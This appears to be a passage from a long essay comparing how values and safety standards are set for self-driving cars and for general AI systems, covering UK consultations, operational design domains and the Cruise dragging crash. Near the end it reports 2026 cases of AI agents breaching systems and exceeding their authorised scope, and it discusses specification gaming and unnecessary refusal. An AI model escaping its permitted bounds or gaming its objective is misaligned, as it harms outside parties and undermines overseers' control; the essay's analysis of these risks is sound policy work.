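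The department also paid for research with people who would not normally reply. In the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 84 people attended six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. They questioned an expert, sorted driving scenarios and looked at accident figures. Most thought that government, not industry, should set the standard. When asked afterwards which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audit, more than twice as many as chose any other option.

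Support for the careful and competent standard rose from 37.9 percent before the workshops to 72.6 percent afterwards. Most of the gain came from people who had been undecided: "not sure" answers fell from 39 to 14, while "no" answers fell from 15 to 9. But participants disagreed about what the standard meant, which weakens the result. Some took "careful and competent" to mean the best 5 percent of drivers, and others thought it described about half. People liked the phrase more when the organisers showed them a graph that placed it well above the average driver. A principle can win wide acceptance because it is fair or because it is vague enough for each person to read their own standard into it, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed here.

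The minister could have chosen a higher standard, since the Act allows one. Many respondents thought the lower one was unambitious for machines that never get tired or drunk. A survey in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* found that 36.8 percent of people would use a car as safe as a careful and competent driver. That rose to 56.5 percent if the car was slightly safer, and to about three in four if it was much safer.

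The department gave two main reasons for staying with "equivalent". Nobody has defined a higher standard, and imposing one would go beyond the coming international rules, which would delay cars that might save lives. The lack of a definition is a poor reason, because the department admits that no clear definition of "careful and competent" emerged either. The argument about delay is better, but it depends on the cars being safer than the drivers they replace, and the department's main evidence for that came from Waymo's record in America.

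### The ten draft principles

The department published its draft statement on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. Under the draft, a self-driving vehicle should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control at all times, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, and behave predictably. It should also improve road safety for everyone, interact safely with other road users and emergency services, stay within its design limits, and suit the territory where it operates.

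Some of these principles settle questions that a carmaker would otherwise settle by itself. Under the principle on territory, any human driving data a company uses to show its car is safe should come from comparable places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and obey the rules. A company that chose its recordings for other reasons would have to justify its choice. The principle addresses the problem of the cyclist whom seven in ten drivers pass too closely, at least where those drivers are breaking the Highway Code.

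Other principles leave the hard decisions open. In the call for evidence, 85 percent of those who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. The draft turns this into a duty to improve safety "for all" while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Suppose self-driving cars cut serious injuries to people in vehicles from 40 a year to 20 in some town, but raise those to cyclists from 10 to 11. The total falls from 50 to 31. This fails if safety must improve for all, but it might pass if only a disproportionate increase is forbidden, because one extra injury is small beside twenty fewer. The Munich planner would need a number here, which anyone could dispute. In Britain the minister will have to decide case by case.

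The draft also does not rank its principles, although they can conflict. Some rural drivers in the workshops worried that a car that kept rigidly to the Highway Code could frustrate human drivers into behaving unsafely. The industry body techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, supports the draft but asks the government to apply the principles flexibly and in context. Lawyers who represent injured people want firmer wording. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, argue that cars should have to take active steps to minimise risk, not merely "seek" to, and that asking a car to "be considerate around" vulnerable people sets a weaker standard than careful and competent driving.

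The department left out three principles discussed in its call for evidence. It considered the ability to drive without human monitoring implicit in the other principles, and thought that other parts of the regulations would deal better with resistance to cyberattack and with explainability, meaning whether anyone can find out why a car did what it did. Of those who answered, 61 percent agreed with this approach and 26 percent disagreed. Some opponents argued that without explanations, outsiders would find it harder to check a car's safety decisions or to tell whether it treats people fairly. They have a point, since a fairness principle is difficult to enforce when nobody can find out why a car acted as it did, though crash statistics for each group would reveal some failures. The department also left passenger wellbeing, software updates and cooperation with investigators to other parts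 of the regulations. It rejected a numerical safety target because British fleets will be too small at first to show whether they meet one.

There is no final statement yet. In October 2026 techUK said the department was about to analyse the responses, after which Parliament must vote. The department expects the whole framework to be in place in the second half of 2027. Passengers in London have been able to book self-driving taxis since September, but each taxi still carries a licensed safety driver, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

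### Authority above and below the state

Much of the British standard will come from a United Nations body in Geneva, where governments agree on common vehicle rules. Its draft regulation on automated driving systems also requires safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would have to run a safety management system, report on how their cars perform in service, and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is free of unreasonable risk. In June 2026 the Department for Transport expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if governments adopted it.

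Common rules make it cheaper to sell a car in many countries. They also limit what national consultation can change, since the department gave alignment with the UN text as a reason not to set a higher standard. Many replies to the call for evidence had urged it to add nothing to that text. A British cyclist can write to her MP about the statement of safety principles but has no comparable way to influence a technical committee in Geneva.

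Local licensing authorities also have a say, because taxi-like services without a driver need their consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers criteria for consent that go well beyond driving: congestion, accessibility, passengers' safety and taxi drivers' jobs. In its reply, techUK argued that local consent works best when it follows the national framework. That would be simpler for operators, but a street can fill with empty cars even if each one drives carefully and competently, and residents are well placed to judge whether they want that.

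### Who chooses the values of general systems

Developers of general AI systems mostly follow the first of these procedures, in which the company decides alone, though they publish more than carmakers do. Anyone can read OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution and object to specific sentences, but the company that wrote the document can revise it at any time without needing outside approval.

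Some developers have asked the public what the rules should be. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the result. Their software sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike. It then scored each statement by, roughly, multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with it, rather than by its overall popularity.

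Suppose one group contains 80 percent of the participants and the other 20 percent:

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |
| B | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.53 |

A wins a simple vote, but the product favours B, which both groups can accept. Using the product comes much closer to Gabriel's overlapping consensus than averaging the Moral Machine responses does. But it also lets a small group block a statement that nearly everyone else supports, even when the small group is wrong.

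Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of the Claude models it released. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries in 2025 and changed parts of its Model Spec in response. These exercises are better than no consultation and in some ways better than the British call for evidence, which received no response from any disability group. But the company decides whether to ask, what to ask and which answers to adopt. A British government consultation has the same weakness until Parliament votes.

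Laws on general AI have so far focused on severe risks and left the choice of values largely to developers. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

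In September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor under such an accord could at most check whether a company follows its own standard.

### What driving law has that AI law lacks

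None of these measures requires a developer to show, before release, that a general system meets a public standard of behaviour. This is their biggest difference from the British Act and California's permits. When Waymo's cars kept driving into roadworks, California could withdraw permission for freeways and leave the rest of the service running. American and European authorities have issued no comparable permits for language-model agents, so they have none to restrict.

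Responsibility is also less settled for AI agents than for self-driving cars. A British self-driving car will have one registered entity that is responsible for its driving. When an agent loses a customer's money, one company may have trained the model, another may have written its instructions and connected it to a bank, and the customer may have described the task badly. The AI Act gives separate duties to those who supply models and those who build or use systems with them, but it does not make one body responsible for everything the agent does in a task.

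Incident reporting exists for general AI systems, but mainly for serious events. For self-driving cars, many respondents to the British call for evidence wanted companies to report near misses as well, because these give warning before anyone is hurt. Industry respondents said such data was neither useful nor practical. A near miss on the road leaves a trace in the car's sensor logs, but if a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice and she ignores it, probably nobody will find out.

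The driving rules would be hard to apply to general AI. British examiners can adapt the framework they already use for learner drivers to self-driving cars, but no comparable test exists for a system whose tasks aren't listed in advance. The standard of a careful and competent human also depends on the job, since an accountant and a nurse need different skills. This suggests approving particular uses, such as managing savings, instead of whole models. Developers also revise models often, and each revision can change behaviour in unexpected places, as happened with the goblins at OpenAI. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new test.

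Another reason not to copy the rules for cars wholesale is that much of what a chatbot does affects only the person who chose it. Parliament does not need to decide whether that person gets blunt or gentle advice. A pedestrian, by contrast, cannot choose which company's values govern the car coming towards her, so all cars must meet one minimum standard. The case for public authority is strongest where a system imposes risks on people who did not choose it, for example when an agent negotiates with strangers or screens job applicants. It is also strong where the user cannot judge the risk, as with medical advice.

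### Legal approval and moral legitimacy

One could object that all this confuses legality with legitimacy. Uber's test car was on the road legally when it killed a woman in Tempe, and the NTSB listed Arizona's weak supervision among the contributing factors. China is a harder case. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, register with the authorities, and uphold "core socialist values". China therefore has much of the machinery that Western AI law lacks, including approval before use by a named authority against a published standard of values. Yet a Chinese dissident has no good reason to regard the result as fair and no safe way to change it.

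Parliament's choice has more authority than a company's, even though the objection is right that approval proves little about whether a system's values are good. People who think the careful and competent standard is too low can campaign, vote, and ask for a revision, and opponents in Parliament can make the minister defend it in public. A user who dislikes a sentence in the Model Spec can put pressure on the company by complaining or switching to another one, but that doesn't help someone affected by another person's agent.

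Legislators are accountable only to their own voters, which matters more for general systems than for cars. Most people who cross British roads can vote for the Parliament that sets the standard. A language model trained in California has users in Lagos and Jakarta who cannot vote in state or federal elections in the US. An international agreement like the UN regulation would give their governments a say, though some of those governments are not accountable to their own citizens either.

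## Bounded operation and a safe way to stop

When California barred driverless Waymos from freeways, the cars could still carry passengers on city streets. The state could ban them from one kind of road and allow the rest because a self-driving car has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains that the domain can specify roads, speeds, weather, places, times of day and kinds of traffic. One company's domain might be 80 square miles of a city, on roads with limits up to 45 mph, day and night, but never in snow.

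### Fewer situations to specify

A boundary makes value specification easier because it limits the people and situations engineers must consider. If a car stays in a few city districts, its developer can find out who uses those streets and ask them how much distance the car should keep from them. The developer can leave questions about mountain passes for later.

In an invented example, five kinds of weather, four levels of light, ten types of road and six speed bands make 1,200 combinations. A car limited to two kinds of weather, two levels of light, three types of road and three speed bands has to handle only 36. Adding snow brings 18 more. If the car then starts misjudging distances, the engineers can check the snow combinations first. If they had added snow and a new city in the same month, they wouldn't know which to check first.

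The domain also describes the real use that tests have to resemble. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund and Warg, 2025) likewise ties safety claims to the domain. A claim made for one intended context does not cover a street or a season outside it, so each expansion needs fresh evidence.

However, people write these descriptions, and they can list only the variations they have thought of. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, note that the description rests on human understanding and shapes data collection, testing and deployment. A condition everybody overlooked will probably be missing from all three. A geographical boundary also does little to limit what people do inside it. *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, an online forum post, lists people who box a car in, throw paint at its cameras or pretend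 to be road workers in order to rob it. All of these could happen on a mapped street in good weather.

### At the edge of the domain

Some limits on the car's operation are marked on its map, and the planner never plots a route across them. Others arise during the trip, such as fog, a dirty sensor or a lane closed for roadworks, and the car has to detect them.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had a ladder of five "degraded states" for faults that appeared on the road:

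| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over somewhere safe and parks |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving software | Slows gradually on the backup software while steering clear of places such as intersections |
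| 5 | Total loss of the main driving software | Stops quickly in its lane |

From the third state down, each state leaves the car less choice about where it stops. These three states end in a minimal risk condition, a stable state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue, usually by stopping in a safe place. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the engineering standard behind the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not the smallest possible.

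A driverless car has no driver to hand control to, so companies employ remote staff. Cruise's remote staff were contractors in Arizona, perhaps 700 to 800 miles from the cars they helped in San Francisco, and nobody watched each car continuously. In the collision described below, they connected within five seconds, but a car at 25 mph travels 56 metres in that time. Remote staff can therefore do very little for a car that is about to crash. They can advise a car that has stopped, but only if it waits for them.

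### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Most of what outsiders know about this crash comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024), one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent's report is heavily redacted. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports into a single timeline.

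At 9:29 pm on 2 October, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green, and a woman began to cross the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

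The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.8 seconds after the first contact, with the woman underneath, and stood still for less than a tenth of a second. Then it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her. Koopman cites calculations in the same report to argue that it could have stopped if it had reacted as soon as she landed in its lane. She was then 6.6 metres ahead, and the car was travelling at 8.2 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s², it needed 4.8 metres to stop, which left about a fifth of a second to react.

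On the dragging, however, Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software's two main responses to a collision were to keep the car where it was or to pull over out of traffic. The choice depended on what the car had hit, which side had taken the impact, and how severe the impact seemed.

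The software used the woman's last tracked position to decide which side of the car had hit her. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that fed this tracking detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and chose to pull over, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and didn't need to move, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map led the software to reject the spot as a place to stop. Cruise's precaution of treating any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person worked as intended, so the wrong choice came from the error about the impact's location, not from losing track of what the car had hit.

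Her trapped body resisted the car's motion and made a wheel spin. The software never identified a person under the car, but it registered the mismatch between the wheels as a fault, entered a degraded state, and stopped the car three seconds later. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

The car was already moving when the remote staff connected. In a second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) argues that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. He can see why engineers might have decided against waiting, since the public had criticised Cruise for stranded cars that blocked traffic.

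That criticism was reasonable, because a stopped car can block an ambulance or cause a second crash. But the two risks are far apart in size. Let q be the probability that somebody is trapped, M the harm of moving in that case, and W the harm to expect from waiting. Moving makes sense only if

q · M < W

Suppose waiting for a minute has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an injury as bad as the one that moving would cause a trapped person. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 10,000. When the car has just hit something its software treats as a person, the software cannot justify an estimate that low. The staff connected in five seconds, and waiting that long would have carried a twelfth of the risk of waiting the full minute.

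Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and reported that the update would have kept the car where it was. California had already suspended the company's permits, partly because Cruise had not told officials plainly about the dragging.

The event happened entirely within the car's domain, on a city street with a 25 mph limit where it was allowed to drive. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian through such an impact. They may have been right, but the car could have waited without tracking her.

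### Adding ranked goals to the domain

An ordinary operational design domain also doesn't specify what the car should give up when its goals conflict. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose a "value-aligned operational design domain" that lists the goals the car may trade against one another and ranks them where a ranking exists. It also sets conditions for entering, staying in and leaving the domain, with the level of confidence the car needs. The exit conditions specify who takes over.

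Their example is a highway trip on which the car may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic without ranking any above the others. The car may enter this domain if it does not plan to leave the highway within 60 seconds, and must hand over control if it is 70 percent confident that it has to leave within 30 seconds. The gap between the two thresholds presumably stops it from switching in and out. The driver accepts a trip up to 20 percent longer than planned. If the car is 85 percent confident that the trip will exceed that limit, it asks the driver what to do.

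Suppose a trip is planned at 60 minutes and the driver allows 20 percent more, so the limit is 72. The car can follow a slow truck to save fuel, or overtake it, without asking anyone. It asks only when the chance of exceeding the limit is at least 85 percent. Then a traffic jam forms, and the car's forecast of the total time is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If the expected time is 75 minutes, the chance of exceeding 72 is 73 percent, so the car doesn't ask. It asks only when the expected time reaches about 77 minutes, which is 29 percent over the plan. That might surprise a driver who entered 20 percent. The confidence threshold has loosened the limit, and an engineer may have chosen 85 percent only to avoid bothering people. Writing values into the domain has produced another implicit value, though anyone who reads the conditions can find it.

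Koopman recommends that a car move only if its software is confident that nobody is under it. That rule would probably have kept the car still in San Francisco, as long as the software did not treat the space as empty after losing track of the person. A rule to stay still if the software is confident that somebody is under the car would not have helped, because the software had no such confidence.

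Handing over control takes time, so the proposed car works out the last moment at which an answer would still be useful and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none comes. This is only a design so far, and Rakow and colleagues leave some questions open, including how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. They suggest rules such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance. A car could satisfy that rule by saving fuel only where this doesn't make the trip longer in time.

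### Counterparts for a general system

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operational design domains for AI in general and criticises audits that assess a system's general properties without considering where people will use it. These domains would need a vocabulary for applications and users instead of roads and weather. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) gives a fuller list for AI agents that help run transport networks, which includes permitted actions, excluded cases, human supervision, fallbacks, and the versions of the model and its tools. Including versions is useful because an updated model is then outside its domain until somebody tests it again.

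An agent's domain would also have to cover what the agent is permitted to do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can navigate a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to at certain hours. During those hours, the hospital's policy puts the corridor outside the robot's domain.

Software can enforce some of these limits by hiding tools from the agent. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), each tool has a risk level and a list of authorisations that must be on record before the agent can see the tool. An agent that handles invoices might start with tools that only read files. The payment tool would appear only once a manager had approved the invoice. Until then the agent cannot pay through that tool, even if an invoice contains an instruction to do so.

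The closest counterparts to the parts of a driving domain might look like this:

| Limit on a car | Limit on an agent | What the agent's limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped streets | Files, accounts and websites it may use | A permitted email can have effects anywhere |
| Maximum speed | Caps on spending or on the number of actions | Small actions can add up |
| Weather | Kinds of request it may accept | It may not recognise an unusual request |
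| One city at a time | Access for a few users first | Each user can bring a new kind of task |

The first row shows the biggest difference. A car confined to a few streets can injure only people on or near them, but an agent confined to a mailbox can persuade a stranger to transfer money from a bank account the agent has no permission to access.

### When halting does harm

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that in high-stakes work an agent should ask for clarification or abstain rather than be confidently wrong. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested a version of this on 12 models in 144 high-stakes scenarios. It compared three ways of prompting them, including an explicit instruction to quit when a task looked too risky or unclear. That instruction made the agents substantially safer and only slightly less helpful, which is encouraging for such a simple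 measure. But because all the scenarios were high-stakes, the study provides little evidence about how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon routine work unnecessarily.

Stopping at once can also be dangerous. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), in which Rakow's team summarises its work, warns that a car that stops whenever it is uncertain could become a hazard. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a heavy load, which it must put down before stopping. Similarly, a system that has begun to intervene against a danger may leave people at greater risk than before if it stops halfway.

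Agents that work only with software face the same problem. Suppose one is moving 1,000 patient records to a new system and deletes each original as it goes. If it halts after 500, doctors using either system will find half the records missing. If it instead copies all the records and checks the copies before deleting any originals, it can stop at any point before the deletion without losing anything. Arranging the task this way keeps a safe place to stop close by, as a hard shoulder does on a motorway, and doesn't require a wiser agent.

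Withholding advice can do as much harm as giving bad advice. A chatbot that refuses to discuss chest pain avoids giving a wrong diagnosis, but the person who asked may then go to bed instead of to hospital. A better minimal response would be to tell them to call an ambulance. Because refusal is not always a safe default, developers have to work out what counts as safe for each kind of task, which is hard for a general system.

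### One general system or many bounded ones

A company can restrict a general model to narrow tasks. It can use one model for an invoice agent, a scheduling agent and a translation agent, and give each its own tools, tests and fallback. On current evidence, *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* favours this kind of division, in which agents interpret situations and organise information, and specialist software or accountable people handle low-level control and safety fallbacks. For a task as narrow as reading invoices, this provides most of the benefit that a car gets from a defined operating domain.

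However, an agent's assignment does not limit what the model can do. An invoice agent built on a general model can still write software and persuade people. Van Lier and colleagues similarly argue that designers cannot fully anticipate what a robot that keeps learning will learn, even when it has one intended purpose, and that the problem is worse when the robot is for general use. Leaving the intended domain is more dangerous for an agent than for a car in one respect, because a car usually drives worse there while an agent may perform very well.

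Several cases in 2026 made this more than a theoretical worry. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

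The first two cases arose in tests of hacking ability, so they don't indicate how often an office agent would exceed its permissions. They do show that an AI agent can search for ways around a boundary. This has no close parallel in driving, where a self-driving car may leave its domain because it fails to detect the edge, but its planner does not search for ways past it.

The reply therefore works best when the tools are narrow and software outside the model enforces the boundary. An agent that can only read invoices and request a payment is bounded much like a car on mapped streets. If the company also gives it a web browser and the staff's passwords, its domain is set mainly by its instructions, which the company relies on the model to follow.

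## Whether driving has a clear objective

Restricting a car to certain streets doesn't determine what it should aim for there. The aim seems easy to define as arriving without hurting anyone, but in 2020 readers of an online forum argued over whether it is that easy.

Their argument began with an article by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints in full. Etzioni proposed several early warnings that human-level AI was close, which he called canaries, and fully self-driving cars were one of them. Driving requires life-critical decisions in real time, he wrote, and AI can fail catastrophically in an unusual situation, such as a person crossing the street in a wheelchair. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, Aryeh Englander (2020) summarised the article and suggested that anyone who managed to deploy fully self-driving cars would already have had to solve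 "more limited versions of AI safety", a point Etzioni had not made. Englander left open whether those solutions would work for general AI.

In the comments on Englander's post, one reader objected that a self-driving car has clear goals, and that failing to recognise an object because of snow is a perception problem that has little to do with value alignment. Another replied that plenty of companies would hire anyone who could write down all of a car's goals in Python code. On this view, the hard part is deciding what to do when it is snowing and something unidentified is ahead. A car that brakes for everything unfamiliar will give its passengers a slow, frustrating ride.

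The two readers then disagreed about what caused Uber's crash in Tempe. The first blamed the system's failure to recognise an object, and the second blamed its one-second wait after detecting something. Both had a point, since the software lost track of the woman's path and also delayed hard braking.

The second reader conceded, however, that driving is not an "alignment-complete" problem, meaning one whose solution would also solve alignment as a whole. What people want from a car is complicated, but less complicated than what they want in general, and the limited kind of safety cars need is reliability in unusual situations. According to a further comment, if cars had to learn by reinforcement, their developers would have to solve at least part of several known problems, including specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designer did not want.

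Both readers accepted that the car should have avoided the woman, but they meant different things by "clear goals". One meant the outcome people want, and the other meant instructions complete enough to produce that outcome.

### What would make an objective clear

People easily confuse three conditions for a clear objective: whether people agree on which outcomes are bad, whether they agree on how much of one bad outcome to accept to avoid another, and whether someone can observe afterwards which outcome occurred. Driving does well on agreement about bad outcomes and on observation, but less well on agreement about trade-offs.

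Knox and colleagues, whose tests showed how lightly published reward functions penalize a crash, name four difficulties in writing down what a car should do. One is the number of attributes to consider. They list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on the world outside. People mostly agree on whether more or less of each is better, such as fewer collisions and less wasted fuel.

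That agreement ranks one trip above another only if the first is at least as good on every attribute. If two trips differ on all eight attributes, and each attribute independently has an even chance of favouring either trip, then one trip is better on all eight in only 1 of 128 comparisons (2 × ½⁸). Real attributes are not independent. A serious crash makes a trip worse on nearly all of them, so people easily agree about crashes. They find it harder to choose between arriving three minutes later and passing a cyclist slightly closer.

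The number of stakeholders makes trade-offs harder still. Passengers, taxi companies, regulators, cyclists and people who live beside the road all have an interest in how a car drives. Knox and colleagues point out that the weight each deserves may vary by region, and even by context for the same car. An ideal design might therefore need many reward functions, or one that takes context as an input.

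There is also no rigorous way to check whether a utility function, a formula that scores a whole trip, matches its stakeholders' interests. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure this. In practice, designers judge the formula by how the trained car drives. In *Being good (at driving)*, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have tried to define good driving for over a century, but that no shared framework yet ties their principles and models together. The paper proposes one, called Drivership.

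The remaining difficulty is delay. Much of a trip's value depends on how it ends, so when a car arrives late it is hard to work out which of thousands of small decisions deserves the blame. This is what tempts designers into reward shaping. But delay makes it hard to assign credit without making the outcome itself hard to see. Within minutes or hours the car has arrived or it has not, and a collision usually leaves evidence. (A cyclist who gives up cycling after a close pass leaves none, so even on the road observation has gaps.)

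Different tasks given to a general system meet the three conditions to very different degrees:

| Task | Agreement on bad outcomes | Agreement on trade-offs | Can anyone observe the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving across a city | High | Partial, with help from traffic law | Usually, on arrival |
| Fixing a fault in software | High | Partial | Partly, by running tests |
| Managing savings | High | Low, since savers differ | After years, and mixed with luck |
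| Advising someone whether to leave a marriage | Often low | Low | Rarely, since nobody sees the alternative |

These ratings are rough judgements, but they suggest that the clarity of an objective depends on the task rather than on whether the system is a car or a general AI. Some of what people ask of a general system has an objective about as clear as driving's. This is difficult for developers because the same model receives all four kinds of request, and it has to estimate how clear each objective is before it can decide how far to rely on its own interpretation.

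### Traffic law as a partial specification

The law has already settled many of the trade-offs that drivers face. Etzioni and Etzioni (2017) argue in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* that a car doesn't need to deliberate about whether to stop at a stop sign, because society has made that decision collectively. They would let the owner decide what the law leaves open, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker. Software that they call an ethics bot could infer the owner's preferences from sources such as purchases and donations, and pass them on to the car.

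Etzioni and Etzioni say the bot would not learn from a reckless owner to speed past schools, because it would handle only the choices that society has left to individuals after judging them not significantly harmful. It is plausible that society has made that judgment about driving, which legislatures have regulated for a century. The assumption is much weaker for AI agents, because a gap in the law may mean only that no legislator has thought about the matter yet.

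*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), which the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes wrote with colleagues at Ford, makes a more ambitious version of the argument. It starts from the fact that the traffic code is only part of the law. Court decisions and jury instructions add a duty of care, which obliges every driver to take reasonable care not to harm others on the road. Together, the code and this duty form a social contract that legislators and judges have refined over decades, and that reflects the balance of safety and mobility society wants. On this view, a car that keeps the contract has met its ethical obligations. The law does not require it to minimise the total harm of a crash.

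They turn the contract into rules for a motion planner:

- Keep the duty of care to every road user, and never breach it towards one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- Break a traffic rule only to avoid an imminent collision that no lawful manoeuvre would avoid, when obeying would do more harm, and without breaching the duty to anyone else.
- Otherwise obey every explicit rule.
- Where a rule calls for judgement, choose what keeps traffic moving, provided the risk is not unreasonable.

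Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, too close for the car to stop in time. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line. American law supports this, because courts accept necessity as a defence when breaking a rule was the only reasonable way to prevent a greater harm. A Texas court has also held that a driver commits no offence by prudently leaving the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. If another car is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even if it will still hit the pedestrian. Gerdes explains in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that the car should try to resolve the conflict with whoever created it, without involving anyone else.

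This answers most trolley cases without using any weights, and unlike a survey it relies on rules that legislatures and courts have made. It also matches the German commission's rule against sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk. But D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, whatever its severity. If swerving would scrape the door of a car creeping along the next lane, and staying put would kill a child, their rules forbid the swerve. Gerdes defends this by arguing that nobody can reliably predict how a collision will turn out, and that people who keep to the rules are entitled to travel safely. His point about prediction is convincing when the oncoming car is doing 80 km/h, but much less so at walking pace, where most people would probably want the car to swerve.

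The word "reasonable" hides another trade-off. The Uniform Vehicle Code, the model for American state traffic codes, requires a following distance that is "reasonable and prudent", and a planner needs a number. If two cars travel at the same speed v and the one in front brakes at b₁, the one behind, with a reaction time t and braking at b₂, avoids hitting it if the gap is at least

v·t + v² / 2b₂ − v² / 2b₁

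At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and both cars braking at 7 m/s², a car needs a gap of 15 metres to avoid hitting the one in front. If the planner assumes that the car in front might brake at 9 m/s² while its own car can manage only 5, the gap grows to 55 metres. Other drivers will keep cutting into a gap that long, but the shorter one leaves no margin for a wet road. D'Amato and colleagues warn that too large a margin can also rule out evasive manoeuvres that a smaller one would allow. In the talk *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes says that a simple model can translate reasonableness into engineering terms while leaving developers some freedom to vary. That freedom covers part of the trade-off between safety and mobility, so the law limits the company's choice but does not remove it.

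### Where law and custom diverge

If a cyclist swerves into the car's path and the other lane is clear, the car may cross a solid line to avoid hitting her. More often she is riding ahead at 20 km/h and the car can follow her safely. No collision is imminent, so necessity does not apply, though many human drivers would cross the line to pass her. Following her for a kilometre takes three minutes, compared with 72 seconds at 50 km/h, and everyone queuing behind is delayed by the same amount.

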